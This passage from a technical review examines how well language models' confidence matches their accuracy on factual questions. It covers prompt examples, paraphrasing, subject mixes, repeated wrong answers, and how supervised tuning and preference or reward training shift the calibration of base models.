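| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

They summarise the trend as calibration that first worsens and then improves. Film reviews fit this well, but OpenBookQA recovered only slightly, CommonsenseQA didn't recover, and on news topics a single example removed most of the error. The low errors without examples are also less impressive than they look, because the model then got fewer than 40% of the OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA questions right. On both tasks it wrote out its reasoning before answering, which can spoil calibration by itself.

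Varying the examples in the prompt improved both accuracy and calibration. With eight different film reviews, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 95% accuracy and an ECE of 0.06. Two ways of filling the prompt with repeated reviews gave 82% accuracy with an ECE of 0.11, and 61% accuracy with an ECE of 0.22.

These results don't show how many examples are best for trivia. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration on multiple-choice questions was better with five examples than with none, the opposite of what happened to LLaMA on most of the tasks above. For open-domain questions, Cole and colleagues compared a fixed set of hand-written examples with examples drawn at random from Natural Questions. All the examples contained both a short and a long answer.

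| Order of answers | ECE of repetition, fixed examples | ECE of repetition, random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer first | 0.177 | 0.133 |
| Long answer first | 0.084 | 0.079 |

Cole and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompt matters little. The difference of 0.04 in the first row is not negligible, but the order of the two answers mattered more than who chose the examples. One possible reason is that a long answer gives each sample more chances to diverge, which would offset some of the overconfidence from sampling at T = 0.5. The comparison did not test reordering the same examples, which had changed GPT-3's results so much.

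### The same question in other words

Rephrasing a question should barely change a model's confidence if that confidence reflects what the model knows. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this on open-domain questions with the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and paraphrased them, for example turning "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" into "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" The model gave 12 answers per question, either all to one wording or spread over up to six. The researchers used how much the answers varied in meaning to predict errors.

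| Model and question set | AUROC, one wording | AUROC, six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

Paraphrasing helped the chat model but made almost no difference to the base model. Cox and colleagues infer that the base model is already well calibrated for each wording. However, they use "calibration" to mean AUROC, so their result concerns only how well the model's confidence ranks its answers.

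The base model's answers also depended on how the question was worded. Cox and colleagues measured how much of the variation in its answers was between wordings rather than within them. With two wordings and six answers to each, about 17% would be between wordings by chance. The base model's share was 34% on TriviaQA and 26% on Natural Questions, compared with 38% and 32% for the chat model. A user who rephrases a question may therefore get a noticeably different confidence, even if the scores rank a thousand questions equally well under either wording.

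Text placed before the question can do more damage to calibration. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, using questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They put an irrelevant introduction before each question, such as a child's plea for help with a school project, and kept the cases in which the greedy answer became wrong. For the base Mistral model with the child's introduction, about 20% of these errors had a first-token probability above 0.5.

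Simhi and colleagues compared the wrong answers to which a Llama model assigned high probability on TriviaQA under two different prompt introductions. The two sets of errors overlapped by 27%, against about 4% expected by chance. Some questions therefore seem prone to errors that the model's confidence doesn't reflect.

This open-domain evidence includes base models but doesn't give a calibration error. Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some confident errors, so an evaluator would also have to count the confident answers that stayed correct to tell whether the introductions made the models overconfident.

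### Subjects whose errors cancel out

A model can be well calibrated on a whole question set even if it is overconfident on some parts and underconfident on others. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about geography and 100 about pop music, and its confidence takes only two values.

| Confidence | Geography | Pop music | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 57 of 60 right | 33 of 40 right | 90 of 100 right |
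| 0.5 | 26 of 40 right | 24 of 60 right | 50 of 100 right |
| ECE | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The model is perfectly calibrated over both subjects combined, but it is underconfident about geography and overconfident about music, so someone who asks only about music will be misled. The combined ECE also depends on the mix of subjects. With three music questions for every geography question, the same model would have an ECE of 0.045.

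In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) measured the calibration of the LLaMA-65B base model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was lower for all subjects combined than for most subjects individually. In an illustration with five subjects, the combined ECE was 0.02, while the ECE for the worst subject, virology, was about 0.07.

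Chance could produce much of that gap. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, or roughly 250 per subject. With ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 0.06 on 250 questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and report the same pattern on a larger set, XNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

Li and colleagues' main experiment is better evidence that the differences are real. They trained a second model to read 20 questions from a group, without answers, and predict how accurate the first model would be above each level of confidence. For 2,000 mixtures of MMLU subjects, they used these predictions to choose a threshold above which LLaMA should get at least 90% right. The thresholds succeeded for 89% of the mixtures, compared with 59% for thresholds based on all the subjects pooled. Part of the gain came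 from training the second model to avoid overestimates, and its thresholds let fewer right answers through. But its predicted accuracy curves were also closer to the true ones, so the questions contained information about how far to trust LLaMA's confidence.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to free-text answers. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument implies that pretraining should remove such errors on subjects the model can recognise, but a narrow subject may be too rare in the training text for this to happen. The nearest open-domain evidence compares whole question sets. For example, Tan and colleagues found in BaseCal that the same base model's ECE varied widely from one set to another.

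According to *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini were better calibrated on the most popular third of a set of facts than on the least popular third. Both models are post-trained, which may explain the difference. A base model could in principle spread its probability over more answers when a fact is rare.

### Answers that are wrong every time

Agreement among samples doesn't reveal a mistake they all share, such as a common misconception. If a model gives popular myths a probability of 0.8 because 80% of the relevant texts repeat them, its ECE on a set of only such questions is 0.8. If 1% of the questions in a trivia set were like this, they could add at most 0.008 to the ECE of the whole set, so a low overall ECE doesn't rule them out.

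A model may also choose a wrong answer because it is famous. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested 22 models, including at least one base model, on multiple-choice questions built from four sets of factual questions. When the models chose very popular options, their accuracy fell sharply while their confidence stayed high. This resembles GPT-3's tendency to answer "America". But the questions were designed to include famous wrong options, whereas a model answering in free text has to produce the famous name itself.

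For free-text answers, the most detailed study is *Too Consistent to Detect* by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025). They call an error self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. They counted these errors on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions, for instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In larger models, self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common, while other errors were much rarer, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total.

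The low temperature makes such errors more frequent, even in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose such a model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and a single alternative 0.2. All 15 samples give the first answer only 3.5% of the time at T = 1, but 40% of the time at T = 0.5. Since that answer is wrong one time in five, self-consistent errors would occur on about 0.7% of such questions at T = 1 and 8% at T = 0.5.

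The study also tested whether other signals could separate self-consistent errors from right answers. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with at least 0.82 for other errors. This follows almost directly from the definition, since entropy is lowest when all samples agree. P(True), the model's own judgement of its answer, was still somewhat useful on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.75. Classifiers trained on hidden states and graded TriviaQA answers did better, at 0.79 to 0.86. A model's judgement of its answer can therefore contain information that agreement between samples lacks, at least in tuned models.

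Different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had made one. Many of these errors probably have a cause specific to the model, because models trained on similar text should share more of them if most were misconceptions widespread on the web. A second model could therefore help catch them.

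Counting how often base models give the same wrong answer in every sample at T = 1 would show how much of this problem comes from pretraining. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a related measurement using the probability of the answer text. In *The Alignment Paradox*, they gave base and instruction-tuned models questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which includes many rarely discussed people and works, and counted wrong answers with a geometric mean token probability of at least 0.95. Base models seldom made such errors, even about obscure subjects, while their tuned versions made them much more often. Only the direction of this result is usable, because the paper's tables contradict one another on the base models' accuracy and error counts. The result also covers only near-certain answers, so base models could still be too confident about rare facts at probabilities of 0.7 or 0.8.

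## What does later training do to the calibration of a base model?

Post-training adjusts a base model's weights in one or more stages. In supervised tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. In preference training, it is given pairs of responses and learns to favour the one that people or another model preferred. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own responses, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward can come from a model of human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from a program that checks answers. Because a tuned model and its base model share their pretraining, comparing them shows how the later stages affected calibration.

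### Early evidence from multiple choice

In an early side experiment comparing models before and after later training, Kadavath and colleagues used RLHF to make the base models from their main study helpful and harmless. The resulting models looked very miscalibrated, which the researchers expected because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired the calibration on three evaluations. At that temperature, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.71 and 0.29.

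One temperature worked for all three evaluations, so RLHF had probably sharpened the models' probabilities without changing their order much. Earlier tests of gender bias support this explanation, since RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

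OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known plots of calibration before and after post-training. OpenAI took a subset of MMLU, grouped the options A to D by the probability that GPT-4 gave them, and plotted how often the options in each group were right. The base model's points lay almost exactly on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074. A change in accuracy probably doesn't explain the increase, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a set of professional and academic exams.

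An ECE over all four options understates the error in the model's confidence in its chosen answer. Suppose a model gives its choice a probability of 0.9 and is right 80% of the time, and the other options share the rest equally. The probability for the choice is off by 0.10 and those for the other options by 0.033 each, so the average error is 0.05, half the error for the choice. At that ratio, the tuned GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 could mean that it was overconfident in its chosen answers by about 0.15. Cole and colleagues point out that the GPT-4 report doesn't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of reinforcement learning.

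### Training or chat format?

Tuned models usually receive questions in a chat template, which marks text as coming from a user or from the assistant. The template could itself worsen calibration. To separate its effect from that of tuning, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested the base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU questions, prompting the tuned versions both with and without the template. The table gives the ECE.

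| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points and ECE by 0.13. The template added another 0.03 to the ECE, so most of the increase came from the training. The tuned Gemma 3 4B got 58% of the questions right, so an ECE of 0.42 means it gave nearly all its probability to a single letter on almost every question. The paper describes an ECE over all four options, but that could not exceed about 0.21 for this model. The figures seem to cover only the chosen option, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-4's.

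Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also had the models judge each option in turn and recorded P(True). The base version had the lower ECE in all six pairs, but a low ECE did not always mean that the judgements were useful. Only one option in four is right, so a model that always outputs 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.1875. The base Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.02 but a Brier score of 0.188, no better than that constant. Llama 3.1 70B is a better example of damage, because its Brier score rose from 0.10 in the base version to 0.18 with tuning and the chat template.

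The tuned models were also more confident in an answer when the template presented it as the assistant's own. Moving the same answer from the user's turn to the assistant's raised P(True) by 0.16 on average. A base model has not yet learned these roles, so this bias presumably comes from post-training.

### Free-text answers

Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among 50 samples for tuned models as well as base models. The tuned models saw the same kind of solved examples, plus an instruction about the form of the answer. Many were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. On mathematics problems from GSM8K, for example, tuned models that wrote out their reasoning were instead underconfident, as base models were. These tuned models were overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct problems.

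More accurate tuned models were not reliably better calibrated. Higher accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence, but Nakkiran and colleagues otherwise found little relation between accuracy and calibration error.

Most released models have gone through several stages of post-training, so a comparison with the base version doesn't show which stage did the damage. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared three versions of Mistral 7B:

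- the base model
- a version with supervised tuning only
- a version with supervised tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training

The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and both the base model and the supervised version were better calibrated. This is a good comparison because the supervised and DPO versions differed only in the DPO training, but it covers only one model family and doesn't include a version trained with reinforcement learning.

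### Why imitation and reward have different effects

Because supervised tuning keeps the pretraining loss, it should also push confidence towards accuracy, as long as its examples give the right answers. A reward has a different effect. Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to two answers, and on questions that look like this one the first answer is right 60% of the time. Let *p* be the probability it gives to that answer. If the model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is

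0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

This is highest at *p* = 1, when the model always gives the likelier answer. But all the samples then agree on an answer that is right only 60% of the time.

In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the weight of the penalty and r(y) the average reward for answer *y*, the best new probabilities are

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

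DPO has the same optimum but trains directly on preference pairs. The next table applies the formula, with β = 1/3, to a calibrated base model when there are two possible answers and only correctness is rewarded.

| Accuracy and base confidence | Confidence after reward training | The same at T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

Reward training makes the model overconfident at every confidence level, and adjusting a single temperature corrects most of this. This may be why the adjustment worked for Kadavath and colleagues, although their reward measured human preferences and not just correctness. A reward that depends on something other than correctness can cause errors that a temperature can't remove. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that the reward models used in RLHF often give higher scores to confident responses, whether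 or not they are right.

Imitation doesn't guarantee calibration either. The loss argument covers only questions like those in the tuning examples, and it fails if training goes on too long. Tan and colleagues compared the stages of Olmo 2 and found that most of the final calibration error was already present after supervised tuning. The base model was better calibrated, so supervised tuning seems to have caused some of that error. Huang and colleagues report that the probabilities of the first answer token became sharper at every stage, beginning with supervised tuning.

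These results don't directly contradict the Mistral comparison, because they measure confidence by token probabilities instead of agreement among samples. A tuned model may word its answers more consistently, which raises its token probabilities without raising its confidence in the facts. Sharper probabilities also don't harm calibration if accuracy rises to match. Still, the claim that supervised tuning preserves calibration rests mainly on theory and results from one model family.

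Reward training could also encourage calibration if the reward were different. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes an earlier method in which the model states a confidence *q* along with its answer, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier score. In its simplest form, this is

R = z − (q − z)²

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability *a* of being right, the average reward is highest at *q* = *a*, where it equals *a*². The model therefore earns most by giving its likeliest answer and stating the true probability that it is right. This rewards an honest stated number, but the model's samples could still agree far more often than they are right.

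### Flan-PaLM

Cole and colleagues repeated their tests with Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM tuned on many tasks written as instructions. Those tasks did not include Natural Questions or AmbigQA.

| Question set | Model | Accuracy | ECE, likelihood | ECE, repetition | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | PaLM | 52% | 0.141 | 0.103 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
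| | Flan-PaLM | 66% | 0.098 | 0.137 | 0.833 | 0.797 |
| AmbigQA | PaLM | 45% | 0.316 | 0.120 | 0.731 | 0.821 |
| | Flan-PaLM | 58% | 0.356 | 0.137 | 0.698 | 0.794 |

They conclude that tuning greatly improved accuracy but worsened both ranking and calibration when likelihood was the confidence score. Their results on AmbigQA support this. On Natural Questions, however, ranking worsened only slightly, and ECE fell by almost a third.

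PaLM's likelihoods were probably too low before tuning. If all of its calibration error on Natural Questions was underconfidence, its average likelihood was about 0.38, against an accuracy of 0.52. For Flan-PaLM, an ECE of 0.098 and an accuracy of 0.66 imply an average likelihood of at least 0.56. Likelihood would then have risen more than accuracy, closing part of the gap. On AmbigQA, where written-out interpretations lower the likelihood, the ECE may have risen because accuracy improved by 13 points and likelihood didn't rise as much. A higher ECE after tuning therefore doesn't always indicate overconfidence.

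Repetition's ECE and AUROC both got worse after tuning on both question sets, as one would expect if the tuned model repeated wrong answers more consistently. But ECE rose by only 0.034 and 0.017, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. On AmbigQA, repetition was still much better calibrated than likelihood.

Flan-PaLM is still the better choice when a model should answer only the questions it is most confident about, because its gain in accuracy far outweighed its small loss in ranking. With repetition as the confidence score, Flan-PaLM could answer 71% of Natural Questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 45% for PaLM. On AmbigQA, the share rose from 26% for PaLM to 53% for Flan-PaLM.

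### When tuning improves calibration

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, report more exceptions. They tested 41 models on sorting requests to a voice assistant, such as "Set an alarm for 7am", into categories. They measured calibration on 500 requests from one dataset with 60 possible labels. The prompt listed the labels but contained no solved examples, and the confidence was the probability the model assigned to the text it wrote. Eight of the models came in both a base and a tuned version.

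| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 23% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50% | 58% | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62% | 65% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 62% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16% | 30% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 44% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 64% | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 65% | 62% | 0.17 | 0.25 |

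Tuning worsened calibration in five pairs and improved it in three. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that its effect is inconsistent. With 500 requests, the small change for Llama 3.2 1B could be due to chance, but the improvements in the two larger Qwen models are too big to dismiss that way.

At least one of the improved models started out underconfident. The base Llama 3.1 8B was right 69% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.31 of its ECE of 0.40, and the rest must come from underconfidence. A likely reason is that a base model without solved examples gives some probability to text that isn't a label. Tuning teaches a model to follow an instruction such as "Reply with the label only", which moves that probability to the labels. A few-shot prompt already moves much of it there in a base model, so tuning would have less of this error to correct.

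Some of the improvement may also come from lower accuracy. Tuning made Qwen2.5 7B less accurate, and if its confidence had been too low before, this alone would have brought its accuracy closer to its confidence. Its Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.153 to 0.160. Tuning improved the Brier score in only two of the eight pairs.

The same sharpening can help or harm calibration, depending on whether the confidence score was too low before tuning. The probability of a single string is often too low, and sharpening can offset this. Agreement among a base model's samples is usually close to its accuracy already, so sharpening makes it too high. The exceptions from intent classification and Flan-PaLM both involve the probability of a string, so they are not evidence that tuning would improve agreement scores.

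### Whether the tuned model loses the information

Adjusting the temperature can't repair everything that tuning changes. In the paraphrase tests by Cox, Xu and colleagues, for instance, the chat version of Llama 2 ranked its answers less well than the base version did. Measuring the tuned model's confidence in another way doesn't help much either. Tan and colleagues tried token probabilities, P(True), confidence stated in words and semantic entropy on three tuned models, and every ECE on TriviaQA was between 0.17 and 0.36.

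Much of the information nevertheless survives inside the tuned model. Rescoring its answers with the base model restored much of the calibration, and a linear map from the tuned model's hidden states did nearly as well. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in a base model's hidden states that corresponds to its stated confidence. Shifting the tuned version's hidden states along the same direction also changed its stated confidence in all three model families tested. The paper suggests that tuned models may still contain the confidence signal but fail to express it accurately. However, the experiment shows only that the direction still influences stated confidence, which it could do without tracking whether the answer is right.

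### Commercial models without a public base version

Nobody outside the companies can run these comparisons on most leading commercial models, because their base versions are not public. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the companies' own reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. The GPT-4 report remains the notable exception, but its calibration plots cover only multiple-choice questions.

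Outsiders can still test the finished model, for example by measuring agreement among samples, which requires only the text of the answers. But such a test can't show whether post-training caused any overconfidence it finds. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on medical exam questions, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The two models differ in both pretraining and post-training, so the comparison can't show which caused the gap.

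The unreleased base versions of commercial models probably have well-calibrated agreement scores on factual questions, since open base models of many sizes did. This guess is tentative because the largest model that Nakkiran and colleagues tested had only 72 billion parameters. Post-training probably makes commercial models overconfident, but by an unpredictable amount. Among the six open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, tuning and the chat template together raised the ECE by 0.05 to 0.36. The effect could also differ if a company rewarded calibration directly, or used far more reinforcement learning than the developers of those models did.
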